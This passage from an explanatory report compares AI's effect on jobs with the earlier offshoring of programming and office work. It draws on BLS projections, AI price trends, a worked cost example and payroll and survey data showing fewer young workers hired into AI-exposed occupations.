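| 2008–18 | Better tools, users' own programs, offshoring | −3% | −50% by 2019 |
| 2010–20 | Demand for software, limited by offshoring | +12% | −41% by 2019 |
| 2016–26 | Offshoring, limited by the cost of managing it | −8% | −59% by 2024 |
| 2019–29 | Offshoring | −9% | −43% by 2024 |
| 2024–34 | Automation, including AI, and work passing to developers | −6% | |

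The BLS cited automation before AI arrived. It put better tools ahead of offshoring in its explanations for 2006 and 2008, and offshoring then became the main reason for about a decade. Dice's *Programming Jobs Face Potential Decline* quotes the projection for 2014 to 2024, in which the BLS expected programmer jobs to fall by 8 percent and noted that companies sometimes hire where wages are lower. The BLS gave no such warning for developers, whose jobs it expected to grow by 17 percent.

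In the 2024–34 edition, the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) no longer mentions programmers abroad. It expects many companies to automate repetitive programming with AI and other technologies, and some of the more skilled tasks to shift to developers. The BLS also lists the factors behind these projections, including "sourcing change", which covers work that moves to outside suppliers. It cites this factor for computer support but not for programming.

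This change in the official account is weak evidence that the cause changed. Revelio's data show that American companies were still expanding their foreign workforces faster than their domestic ones between 2019 and 2024. The BLS bases its reasons on research and interviews, but it does not estimate how many jobs each one accounts for. Five successive BLS projections also badly underestimated how fast programmers' jobs would disappear, whatever reason the BLS gave.

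### Projections to 2035

The BLS expects employment of software developers and programmers to keep diverging. It projects that the number of developers will rise 10 percent, from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035. WageDex reports a projected fall of 7.3 percent for programmers. Total US employment is projected to grow by 3.5 percent. The BLS expects developers to benefit from work on AI, robotics, connected devices and security.

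The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) has become much less optimistic about developer jobs, however. *AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (2025) forecast growth of 17.9 percent from 2023 to 2033. The forecast fell to 15.8 percent a year later, and *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) still gave that figure in July 2026. In August the BLS cut it to 10 percent. It now expects fewer developers in 2035 than it had previously expected in 2034.

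AI may explain some of the cut. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists computer and mathematical occupations among the areas where AI-related changes are concentrated. But the BLS expects AI to create demand for software as well as save labor, so AI pushes the projections in both directions.

The projections also assume that technology will advance about as fast as it has in the past. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) adjusts for new technology conservatively, when it has convincing evidence of a lasting change (*Employment Projections*, 2026). *Incorporating AI impacts in BLS employment projections* (Machovec, Rieley and Rolen, 2025) illustrates this approach with case studies of individual occupations. The BLS leaves out AI's effect on each industry's productivity because it has no data on it. It warns that if technology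 advances much faster than before, its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results".

The BLS defends its assumption by noting that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers need time to work out how to use it. Recent job losses among programmers fit that argument poorly. The BLS now expects programmer employment to fall about 7 percent over ten years, but it fell an average of 11 percent a year between 2019 and 2024.

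## How does AI differ from an offshore workforce?

Managing an AI agent, a program that works through a job step by step with little supervision, is a lot like managing an offshore supplier, because someone has to specify the work, check it and fit it to the business. But the price of AI is falling, its abilities keep growing, and anyone with a computer can use it, including the workers it might replace. Most of these differences suggest that AI will spread faster than offshoring did. The main thing slowing it down is the cost of checking its work, which hardly changes when AI gets cheaper.

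### What carries over

Ayende, the developer who compared AI coding to offshoring, took several working rules from offshoring. No client who survived offshoring tried to send out a whole product at once, so he advises developers to divide the work into stages and review each one before starting the next. He also advises designing a system so that its parts need little contact with each other, instead of building elaborate ways for many agents to communicate. At Lucent, software changes took longer when they involved more people, and the same might be true of agents.

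A new drawback of having AI write code is that programmers no longer learn what a problem involves by writing the code themselves. Ayende points out that they still need that understanding and now have to get it some other way.

AI may also reduce the cost of passing on knowledge of a company's business. Dibbern and colleagues found that offshoring cost a German financial company the most when suppliers had to learn its business, and some Indian suppliers lost a third of their trained staff each year. An agent knows no more about the company's forgotten rules than a new supplier does. But once somebody has written the rules down, any number of agents can read them, without losing that knowledge to staff turnover.

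In a survey of 1,106 employed Americans, one in five said AI now does work they once gave to a coworker or contractor. The survey is described in *Economic impact of AI* by Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

### Engineers are scarce, and so are chips

Offshoring could grow only as fast as India and other countries trained engineers. By Dossani and Kenney's figures, the number of Indian programmers working on American software rose roughly elevenfold in ten years, from about 18,000 in 1995 to 193,000 in 2005. According to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*, the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or about elevenfold every two years.

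Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, used projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits production of AI chips, to estimate how many agents the chips produced through 2027 could run. Working nonstop, agents based on the best models could match the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, compared with about 100 million knowledge workers in the United States. With a cheaper Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, the same chips could match the hours of 8 billion full-time employees.

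These figures are upper limits. Much of the hardware will train new models or answer chatbot questions, and some will sit in warehouses until data centers are ready. In a separate estimate of revenue, Li and Bye assume that a fifth of the capacity serves paying customers. Applying that share to the hours would leave the equivalent of 28 to 140 million workers. An hour of an agent's time also differs from an hour of a person's, since agents can work much faster but the quality of their work varies.

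Even so, the estimate weakens the Economic Innovation Group's main reason for expecting a slow shock, which was that replacing millions of workers would take a vast amount of hardware. That hardware may exist by the end of 2027.

AI computing capacity is scarce for now. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for AI output appeared to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it, although Li (2026), in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, estimated that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in one year while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. If demand stays ahead, prices will fall more slowly, much as rising pay in Bangalore narrowed the saving from offshoring. But building a data center takes much less time than educating an engineer, so a shortage of chips is likely to delay AI less than a shortage of engineers delayed offshoring.

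### A falling price

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five standard tests in math, science and games such as chess. It fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model scored 75 percent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later the company's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

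The price of a given level of AI performance falls fastest when that level is new. It drops 66 percent a quarter at first and 32 percent a quarter two years later, which is still nearly fivefold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that AI companies can charge a premium for a new ability until competitors catch up. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimated a slower overall decline of 5- to 10-fold a year.

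However, reaching a test score is not the same as finishing a job. In *The Price of Intelligence*, Zhu (2026) collected 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and adjusted them for the quality of each model. Prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Without the adjustment, using the method that statistical agencies apply to software, they fell by only about 10 percent. Zhu's figure is probably smaller than the 13-fold figure partly because Roodman and Bye followed the cheapest model that could reach a score, while Zhu covered the market more broadly.

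Zhu could not establish that the price per completed task had fallen. Newer "reasoning" models write out long intermediate steps before they answer, and buyers pay by the amount of text. If the price of text halves but the model writes twice as much, the task costs the same. Zhu's adjustment for quality also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included. Leaving out those whose questions may have leaked into the models' training data changed the estimated fall in price by 0.49 log points a year, two thirds of its size.

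In a comment on Roodman and Bye's post, Nils Lehr also suggested that part of the fall in prices may be a subsidy that could end, because investors' money lets AI companies sell at a loss.

### The arithmetic with AI

Consider again the program that takes 1,000 hours to write, with programmers who cost $100 an hour in Seattle and $30 in Hyderabad. Writing it in Seattle costs $100,000. Offshoring it costs $50,000, including 200 hours of coordination in Seattle. For work delegated to AI, the model in *Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026) gives a cost of

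*C*ₐ + *C*ᵥ + (1 − *p*) × *φ* × *C*,

where *C*ₐ is the price of the AI, *C*ᵥ is the cost of checking, *p* is the chance that the AI gets the work right, *φ* is the chance that the checker catches an error, and *C* is the cost of doing the work by hand.

Suppose the AI costs $39,000 in the first year, and its price then falls 13-fold a year. Specifying and checking the work takes 200 Seattle hours, as it did with offshoring. The AI gets a tenth of the work wrong and the checkers catch every error, so Seattle programmers redo 0.1 × 1 × $100,000 = $10,000 worth of work. These figures are illustrative.

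| Cost of the project | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI price | $39,000 | $3,000 | $231 |
| Specifying and checking | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Redoing faulty work | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| **Total** | **$69,000** | **$33,000** | **$30,231** |
| Total if the AI price only halves each year | $69,000 | $49,500 | $39,750 |
| Total if the AI price stays the same | $69,000 | $69,000 | $69,000 |

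In the first year offshoring is cheaper than AI. In the second year AI is cheaper by about a third, and people's time makes up 91 percent of the remaining cost. The third year's fall in price saves less than $3,000 because the price is already a small part of the cost. From the second year, the time people spend specifying and checking the work is the main limit on further savings, even if the price only halves. If the price per completed task does not fall, which is consistent with Zhu's results, offshoring remains cheaper throughout.

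By the third year, a cheaper model would save little, but one accurate enough to halve the time spent on specifying and checking would save $10,000. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that the cost of automating work will keep falling while the cost of checking it rises, because experts are scarce and some errors take a long time to appear. A 20 percent pay rise for the people who specify and check the work would add $4,000 to the project's cost, more than the AI's price fell between the second and third years.

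The example also shows how AI and offshoring could affect American jobs differently. Offshoring leaves 200 hours of work in Seattle per project, and AI leaves 300. Suppose customers always spend the same total on software, so that halving the price doubles the number of projects. Offshoring would then keep 400 of the original 1,000 hours in Seattle, because 60 percent of the money goes to Hyderabad. AI in its third year would keep about 990, because almost all the money pays for specifying, checking and correcting the work. But that would require customers to want more than three times as many projects. The jobs would also go to people who can review code rather than beginners who write it.

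### When nobody checks

A company could also stop checking the AI's work. In the third year, it would save the $10,000 for corrections and part of the $20,000 for specifying and checking, since somebody would still have to specify the work. But it would release the faulty tenth of the work. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* predicts that many companies will do this, so a shortage of checkers would let hidden risks build up instead of slowing the spread of AI. An offshore client could skip the checks too, but it still had to pay the supplier, so it had less reason to.

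*Execution and Evaluation* (2026) models what happens when the volume of work grows faster than the capacity to check it. A share *m* of the checking is automatic, and people do as much of the rest as they can. The fraction they can cover is their available hours divided by the hours needed to check all the work. For example, a team with 100 hours a week for review, at half an hour per change, can review 200 changes. If AI produces 500 a week, the team can review 40 percent of them. If automated tests handle half the checking (*m* = 0.5), the total covered is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4, or 70 percent.

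Better automated tests would therefore help this team more than cheaper AI, which would only add to the backlog of unchecked changes. The model doesn't estimate how many errors those changes contain. A good test may catch most errors in software, but there is no equivalent test for a strategy memo, so AI may spread faster in programming than in other office work that looks equally exposed to automation.

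### A widening set of tasks

A programmer in Hyderabad could do almost any programming task that one in Seattle could, given the same information. Distance limited which tasks were worth sending abroad, and that limit eased gradually as companies gained experience and communications improved. AI is limited by what it can do, which can change suddenly. In the *Trading Tasks* model, better communications make every task cheaper to offshore, but the tasks that are easiest to offshore still move first. A new AI model may do well at a task that earlier models couldn't do, yet still fail at something people find easy, so AI may not automate tasks in the order that companies offshored them.

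Blinder's estimate assumed that no unforeseen technology would arrive. According to a 2022 article by Michael Handel for the Bureau of Labor Statistics, by about 2015 computers had made remarkable advances in translation, speech recognition and image recognition, at a speed that surprised even experts in the field. An estimate of AI exposure has the same weakness, because it describes what AI could do at the time of the rating.

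That is a reason to expect more displacement than a current list of exposed tasks implies, but the best models still fall short on ordinary work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that in November 2026 the group gave six models, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, although those two models led its index of AI capabilities. The offshore programmers of the 2000s had to overcome distance, but many could already meet a professional standard.

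### Workers who use it themselves

Managers decided whether to offshore, and it made sense only on a large scale. Paying somebody $50,000 to manage the supplier uses up the whole saving on the 1,000-hour project, so a company needs several such projects to come out ahead. An accountant or programmer can use AI on a job that takes an hour, so AI can reach small companies and small tasks that were never worth offshoring.

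AI can also make the workers it puts at risk more productive. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025), in *Technology and Labor Markets*, studied this effect in past technologies by comparing the text of patents with descriptions of each occupation's tasks, decade by decade from 1850. The more exposed occupations, whose tasks more closely resembled new patents, later lost jobs relative to others. But among occupations with the same average exposure, those where it was concentrated in a few tasks did better, because workers could spend more time on the rest. A programmer with 60 percent exposure is therefore safer if AI does most of the coding and none of the client work than if it does 60 percent of every task.

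Programmers abroad have the same AI tools. If AI halves the hours needed to write the program in both places, it costs $50,000 to write in Seattle and $15,000 in Hyderabad. The 200 hours of coordination still cost $20,000, so offshoring saves $15,000 instead of $50,000. AI could therefore bring some work home even if it raises productivity equally in both places. But if AI also takes over much of the coordination, for example by drafting specifications or translating messages, offshoring could become more attractive.

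### Where the money goes

When an American company pays a programmer in Hyderabad, some of the money returns as demand for American exports. The programmer may buy American software, or an Indian airline carrying more passengers may order American aircraft. The benefit is indirect and rarely reaches the person who lost the work.

Unlike an offshore worker, an AI agent earns no wages to spend. Payment for its work goes to the AI company, which spends much of it on chips, buildings and electricity. Spending on AI data centers, hardware and networking reached 1.4 percent of US GDP in early 2026, double its earlier share, according to Epoch AI. This spending creates few jobs compared with the number at risk. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects the industry that includes data processing and web hosting to add 120,400 jobs between 2025 and 2035. It expects office and administrative support occupations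 to lose 752,100, partly because of automation tools that include AI.

As AI gets cheaper, where the payment goes matters less and who keeps the saving matters more. In the third year of the example, the AI company receives $231 and the saving is almost $70,000. If competition passes the saving on to customers, they can spend it on other things, which creates work elsewhere in the economy. If the company using AI keeps it, its owners gain, and they may spend less of it on things that employ people. Who kept the saving also mattered with offshoring, but there was less of it to divide. The larger saving from AI could raise or lower employment, depending mostly on competition among the companies that adopt it.

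### The argument from history

The Bureau of Labor Statistics bases its projections on earlier technologies, which changed occupations gradually. It says the assumption that technology will progress at its historical rate has "generally proven strong", but acknowledges that it might not hold for AI.

The BLS projections are steady partly because they assume that the economy will be at full employment in the final year. If AI made every industry more productive by the same amount, the projections would show more output and the same number of jobs. They can show which occupations AI might shrink, but they cannot predict mass unemployment, so the forecast of 5.9 million more jobs by 2035 is not evidence against mass unemployment.

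Handel's *Growth trends for selected occupations considered at risk from automation* takes 27 occupations that widely cited writers had named as vulnerable to robots and AI, and compares their employment growth between 2008 and 2018 with earlier BLS projections.

| Occupation | Projected change, 2008–18 | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| Interpreters and translators | +22.2% | +49.4% |
| Customer service representatives | +17.7% | +32.0% |
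| Personal financial advisors | +30.1% | +30.4% |
| Heavy truck drivers | +12.9% | +8.9% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | +8.1% | −20.5% |
| Computer programmers | −2.9% | −41.3% |
| Telemarketers | −11.1% | −50.9% |
| All 27 occupations | +7.8% | +7.5% |
| All US occupations | +10.1% | +6.6% |

Occupations that were predicted to disappear grew slightly faster than the rest of the economy. Translators are the most striking case, because machine translation improved greatly over the same decade. Handel argues that writers on automation tend to ignore rising demand. For instance, cheaper financial advice may attract customers who could never afford a human adviser.

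Handel also measured how often occupations shrink rapidly. Frey and Osborne forecast that 47 percent of jobs were at high risk of automation. If all of those jobs disappeared within 20 years, employment across the economy would fall by about 27 percent a decade. The occupations that shrank by 25 percent or more a decade between 1999 and 2018 held only 9 percent of jobs at the start of that period.

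This is good evidence that forecasters exaggerated the threat from the robots and AI of the 2010s, but it doesn't cover language models, which became widely available after Handel's data end. The average also hides large errors in both directions. Programmers lost 176,400 jobs, while the BLS had projected a loss of 12,300, and gains elsewhere offset the difference. Programming and telemarketing can both be done remotely, and both shrank very fast while the economy as a whole changed gradually. So history is much stronger evidence for gradual change in total employment than for gradual change in programming.

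History is also a less reliable guide to which workers will lose out. Liu and colleagues found that over the twentieth century new technology consistently favored occupations with more education, higher pay and more women. Their model predicts that AI will do the opposite, because it mainly replaces cognitive work. Technology's effect on cognitive jobs had already changed once: occupations whose cognitive tasks were more exposed to new technology gained jobs before the 1960s and lost them afterwards.

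### If AI speeds up its own research

People who expect faster change reply that earlier technologies did not improve themselves. Offshore teams got better with experience, but they did not make the next generation of engineers learn faster. If AI systems take over AI research, each improvement could bring the next one sooner, and employers' past pace of adjustment would be little help in predicting what comes next.

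In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario built around this idea, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. At publication in April 2025, they considered 2027 the most likely year for artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of work, though their median estimates were somewhat later.

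The disagreement comes down to whether all of the research can be sped up. Suppose an advance that takes researchers 12 months doubles the speed of research. The next advance of the same size takes 6 months, the one after that 3, and an unlimited number would fit into two years. But if half of the work can't be hurried, because researchers must wait for experiments on scarce chips, the advances take 12, 9, 7.5 and 6.75 months, and none can take less than 6. Progress would end up twice as fast as before, a large gain but not an explosion.

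In July 2026 Epoch AI published an argument by the economist Phil Trammell that coordination could limit progress even with millions of automated researchers. Progress may depend on how well they can divide a problem, communicate and combine their results. Offshoring ran into a similar limit, because splitting work between more people added the work of combining the pieces. Agents can share information much faster than engineers in two time zones, but nobody has yet shown how much that helps with research, where it is often unclear how to divide the problem.

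The forecasts published in 2026 differ widely. In August the BLS projected that computer and mathematical jobs would grow by 7.3 percent over ten years and that office and administrative support jobs would shrink by 4 percent. In October Li and Bye calculated that if the leading AI developers' revenue kept growing fivefold a year, it would reach about $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027. Their hardware estimate implied even higher revenue, between $2.6 and $5.3 trillion at current prices, so companies may be building for faster growth.

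Li and Bye do not predict that the revenue will arrive, and they warn that there could be more agents than work for them to do. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of displacement, because customers may pay for AI to do things that nobody did before. But revenue of a trillion dollars a year would be hard to explain if employers were still working out how to use AI.

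## What has AI done so far to jobs that were rated offshorable?

Employment in the occupations most exposed to AI, many of them office jobs that Blinder rated offshorable, has kept growing since ChatGPT came out in November 2022. But young people now find it harder to get into these occupations. In American payroll records, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed jobs is 19 percent lower than it would be if it had kept pace with their employment in other jobs. The gap opened mainly because employers hired fewer beginners, not because they laid people off. Economists disagree about how much of it AI caused.

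### A gap among the youngest workers

The most detailed evidence comes from ADP, which runs payroll for more than 26 million American workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) tracks full-time staff at a fixed set of ADP's client firms, between 3.5 and 5 million people a month, from January 2021 to June 2026. It uses the Eloundou ratings to sort occupations into five groups by their exposure to AI.

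Employment in the whole sample grew by about 6 percent between November 2022 and June 2026, and in the most exposed group by about 4 percent. The difference is much larger among 22- to 25-year-olds, whose employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10 percent in the other three. Relative to the other three groups, young workers' employment in the two most exposed groups therefore fell by 19 percent (89/110 = 0.81), compared with 15 percent in July 2025.

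These missing jobs hardly affect the total. Workers aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and about 57 percent of them were in the two most exposed groups in 2022. A 21-point gap in their growth therefore amounts to less than about 1.2 percent of all jobs in the sample (0.1 × 0.57 × 0.21).

Almost everyone who was 22 to 25 in November 2022 had left that age group by June 2026, so most of the young people now in exposed jobs started after ChatGPT came out. The 19 percent therefore roughly measures how many fewer beginners entered these jobs.

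Hiring rates support this reading, because the gap between the most and least exposed occupations opened after 2022. Since then, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed, whereas layoffs would have raised it. Pay differs little between exposed and unexposed jobs, although the data cover only base salaries, not bonuses or shares.

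Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young workers' employment fell most in occupations where Claude users mostly hand tasks over instead of working on them with the AI. A one-standard-deviation rise in that kind of use went with a fall of about 10 percent for 22- to 25-year-olds, and the effect faded with age. Where people mostly work alongside Claude, employment of workers in their forties grew slightly faster. Beginners may be more affected because they have mainly textbook knowledge, which AI may replace more easily than knowledge gained on the job.

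### What national surveys show

The firms in the ADP sample are larger than average, and exposed occupations make up a larger share of their workforce than of the country's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore compared their results with the American Community Survey, the Census Bureau survey that Ozimek used. In the payroll data, young workers' employment grew 13.2 points less in the most exposed group than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. In the survey, the gap was only 2.2 points, which is within the margin of error.

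The payroll data and the survey show similar gaps in professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. They differ mostly in schools, health care and government. The payroll figure may therefore be a better guide to the office jobs that companies could once have sent abroad than to young people's jobs in general. The Census Bureau also changed how it weights the survey in 2024, which accounts for part of the difference.

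Massenkoff and McCrory instead used the Current Population Survey to compare unemployment among the quarter of workers with the highest observed exposure to AI and the 30 percent with none. Unemployment has followed a similar path in both groups since the pandemic, and the small increase in the gap since ChatGPT came out is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The method could detect a difference of about one percentage point, so it would have picked up a "Great Recession for white-collar workers", in which unemployment in the exposed group doubled from 3 to 6 percent.

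Unemployment figures can miss young people who never get a first job, because the survey records no occupation for them and some stop looking for work. Massenkoff and McCrory therefore measured the share of 22- to 25-year-olds who started a new job each month. The rate held steady at about 2 percent for unexposed occupations and fell by about half a percentage point for the most exposed. Averaged over the period since ChatGPT came out, entry into exposed jobs was 14 percent lower than in 2022. That result is barely statistically significant, and there was no such fall among workers over 25. Some of the young people may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken other work or gone back to school.

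### Canada, France and Ireland

Canadian data show a similar change in hiring. The Bank of Canada estimated that unemployed people were less likely to find a job if AI could do all of the work in their occupation than if it could do none, by an average of 2.2 percentage points in 2015–19 and by 13.9 points in 2025. The estimated difference in the rate at which people left or lost jobs stayed near zero.

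No real occupation is at either extreme, so actual differences are smaller. The estimates imply that the job-finding gap between two people whose occupations differ by 30 points in exposure was about 0.7 points before the pandemic and 4.2 points in 2025.

Statistics Canada's job counts suggest much less disruption. Mehdi and Frenette (2026), in *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, sorted occupations into those that AI seems likely to replace, those where it would mostly help, and those it hardly affects. From November 2022 to December 2025, employment grew at about the same rate in all three groups, among both younger and older workers. Job vacancies fell about equally in exposed and unexposed occupations.

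These results can be compatible if employers are both hiring less and losing fewer people. In the three months to November 2025, Canada's hiring rate was 22 percent below its 2017–2019 average and its layoff rate was 9 percent below, according to Indeed Hiring Lab, the job search site's research arm. A market with so little hiring is hard on beginners whether or not AI is involved. *The Weakest Link*, a study of young Canadians, attributes more than 89 percent of the recent rise in youth unemployment to weak hiring. Mehdi and Frenette found that the number of employees aged 15 to 29 grew by about 5 percent while the population that age grew by 9 percent. MoneySense reports that a later Statistics Canada study also found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring.

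French companies have also hired fewer young people on permanent contracts since the end of 2022, and hiring fell more in occupations exposed to AI. But fewer contracts are ending too, and companies that use AI intensively do not differ significantly from others in total employment, according to Banque de France's *Generative AI*. That could change. Genre and Parpais surveyed about 7,000 French firms in early 2026 and found that two thirds of those with at least 20 employees already used generative AI. The firms expected it to reduce employment moderately over the next three years.

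Gizmodo reports that an Irish government report likewise found that companies had adjusted to AI mainly by changing whom they hire. The accounting firm PwC, for instance, dropped a plan to hire 100,000 people by 2026, and its chairman cited AI as the reason.

### Four occupations

Any effect of AI on American programmers is hard to separate from older causes of job loss, because about 70 percent of the jobs they lost between 2008 and 2024 were gone by 2019.

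INSEE (2026), the French statistics office, found that employment in the computer programming industry, which also employs developers, had begun to fall over the previous two years in the United States and France, even as the industry's value added (its sales minus what it buys from other firms) rose. This is what you would expect if AI were writing code, but it could also happen if companies stopped developing new products and cut staff while continuing to sell existing ones.

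**Developers.** The BLS counted 1.4 percent more developers in 2025 than in 2024, compared with average growth of about 4 percent a year since 2008. One year's change may be a poor guide to the trend, but the slowdown is consistent with the lower forecast that the BLS published in August. Developers' work has changed too. *Rethinking Automation Risk* (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026) cites a Spotify announcement that most of its developers now review AI-written code and no longer need to write their own.

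Younger developers have done worse than older ones. In Canada, Mehdi and Frenette found that coding jobs grew about as fast as other jobs between November 2022 and December 2025, but the gains went mostly to people aged 30 to 49, while the number of coders under 30 stagnated. In the ADP data, however, the pay of American developers aged 22 to 25 rose somewhat faster than that of older developers for a time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that companies may have cut back most on their lowest-paid recruits, which would raise the average pay of those who remained.

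The number of customer service representatives was still growing quickly in the decade to 2018. Since then, employment of young representatives has fallen in the ADP data, while employment of older ones has stayed fairly stable or grown, according to SIEPR, a Stanford research institute.

The cause of an individual closure is seldom clear. In February 2026 the clothing retailer H&M announced 181 layoffs at a customer service call center in Chicago without mentioning AI. A company might close a call center because a chatbot answers customers' questions, because staff in another country answer them, or because customers call less.

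**Data entry.** Data entry clerks top the Bank of Canada's list of the occupations most exposed to AI. But American data entry jobs were already shrinking in the decade Ozimek studied, and Mehdi and Frenette note that clerical jobs in Canada have generally been falling over time, so a further fall is not by itself evidence that AI is the cause.

### What else could explain the slump in software hiring?

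Young software workers faced several setbacks at about the same time. Technology companies had hired heavily during the pandemic. Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, which made new products more expensive to fund. A US tax change that took effect the same year stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development immediately, so a company could owe tax on a profit it had not really made. ChatGPT came out that November.

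Iscenko and Millet (2026) argue that the pattern in the ADP data is wrongly attributed to AI, and their main alternative explanation is interest rates. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and other explanations by comparing the most and least exposed groups of occupations while holding one other characteristic constant. The table shows how much less young workers' employment grew in the most exposed group than in the least exposed, at firms in the data since 2018.

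| Held constant | Gap in job growth, ages 22–25 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 points |
| Whether people can do the job from home | 17.3 points |
| How often job postings offer remote work | 15.2 points |
| Share of workers with a college degree | 9.1 points |
| Interest rates, remote postings and degrees together | 8.0 points |

**Interest rates** make almost no difference in this test, and the gap kept widening after rates had peaked and begun to fall. However, the test's measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from the years before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, such as construction, so it may understate how much higher rates hurt software companies.

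Pandemic hiring explains part of the fall. Young workers' employment in the most exposed occupations rose about 13 points relative to the least exposed by mid-2020, then fell about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall only reversed the earlier rise, and were complete by November 2022. The other 17 took relative employment below its pre-pandemic level.

The tax rule mainly affected companies that develop software, and much of the pandemic hiring happened there too. Brynjolfsson and colleagues got similar results when they left out computer occupations and when they left out technology firms, which shows that young workers have also lost ground in exposed jobs outside software. These results don't explain the slump within software, where the tax rule, high interest rates and over-hiring may all have mattered.

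**Education** is the most serious rival explanation for the gap. Controlling for the share of workers with degrees halves the gap, and with all three controls the remaining 8 points are no longer statistically significant. Pandemic school closures may have left recent graduates less prepared for work. But exposed jobs usually require a degree, and if AI replaces what people learn in college, controlling for education removes some of the effect of AI. The gap also appears in occupations where fewer than 30 percent of workers have degrees, so education can't explain all of it.

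**Remote work** may also discourage companies from hiring beginners, who are harder to train at a distance. Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job postings in four English-speaking countries between 2017 and 2025. According to HRD's *Is it really AI hollowing out Canadian junior jobs*, they found that the effect of AI on junior hiring largely disappeared after they accounted for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed their method as closely as they could with the ADP data and still found an effect of AI exposure. The two studies define junior workers differently, one by a seniority rating for each role and the other by age. Postings are also an imperfect record of hiring, because AI makes them easy to write and employers may post jobs they have little intention of filling.

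Offshoring could explain some of what these studies attribute to remote work. If companies fill remote junior jobs abroad, junior hiring at home will fall most in occupations suited to remote work. Offshoring could also produce the same age pattern as AI, because the simple, well-specified tasks that users delegate to Claude are also the easiest to offshore.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap persists among occupations that people can't do from home, and they took this as a sign that outsourcing is not the only cause. But the exposed occupations in that group include bookkeeping clerks, whom Blinder scored at 84 for offshorability. An employer that needs its bookkeepers to work in an office may still be able to locate that office in Manila.

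Timing is better evidence against offshoring as the main cause of the gap among young workers. In Revelio's data, the share of American companies' employees who worked abroad grew more slowly after the middle of 2022, just as the gap was opening. To be the main cause, offshoring would have had to speed up or shift sharply toward junior jobs.

### Layoffs that companies attribute to AI

US employers announced 300,749 job cuts, for all reasons, in the first four months of 2026, according to a count by the consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas that Broady and colleagues cite. At that pace, the total for the year would be about 900,000. Even if AI had caused all of these cuts, they would be only about 3 percent of the roughly 30 million US jobs that disappear in a normal year.

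Companies that mention AI when they cut jobs may also mean different things by it. Meta announced in May 2026 that it would cut 10 percent of its staff as part of changes to improve its "AI workflows", which suggests that AI would do some of the work. Oracle began layoffs that could affect 20,000 to 30,000 people while it increased its spending on AI data centers. It may be cutting those jobs because it needs the money, even if no AI system can do the work. The Challenger report made the same point about the technology industry.

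*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (2026), from the French Treasury (DG Trésor), finds that the first redundancies attributable to AI are mainly in finance and information technology, the most exposed industries. It also reports that companies sometimes blame AI for redundancies they made for other reasons. AI can be a more flattering explanation than falling sales or too much hiring in 2021.

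In surveys, few businesses report cutting jobs because of AI. Mehdi and Frenette report that 12 percent of Canadian businesses used AI to produce goods or services in 2024–25, and about 6 percent of those, or about 0.7 percent of all businesses, said they had reduced employment because of it. The survey doesn't show how many people lost their jobs, or whether companies that used AI took work from competitors that then shrank.

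Counts of layoffs can therefore misstate AI's effect on jobs, because they include cuts that had other causes and leave out the people companies decided not to hire. Those missing hires account for most of the gap in the payroll data.

### Compared with the early years of offshoring

So far, AI has opened about the same gap in total employment growth between at-risk occupations and others as offshoring did in its early years (see table). The offshoring figures come from Garner's study and the totals in Ozimek's.

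| Comparison | Period | Gap in job growth | Gap per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service jobs at risk of offshoring and other service jobs | 2000–2002 | 1.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Highly offshorable jobs and all US jobs | 2007–2017 | 7–10 points | 0.7–1 points |
| Jobs most exposed to AI and all jobs at the same firms | November 2022–June 2026 | 2 points | 0.6 points |
| Jobs more and less exposed to AI, ages 22–25 only | November 2022–June 2026 | 21 points | 6 points |

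These are rough comparisons. The first period included a recession, which may have hit offshorable jobs harder than others, and the second included a worse one. The AI figures come from firms that stayed in business throughout, which tend to grow faster than average.

Measured per year, the gap for young workers is roughly six to ten times as large as the other gaps, but there is no equivalent figure for offshoring. Garner and Ozimek counted workers of all ages together, so their studies would have missed the effect if offshoring mainly took the simple jobs where graduates would have started, as Yourdon feared. The large gap among young workers could be new, or offshoring could have caused a similar one that researchers lacked the data to see.

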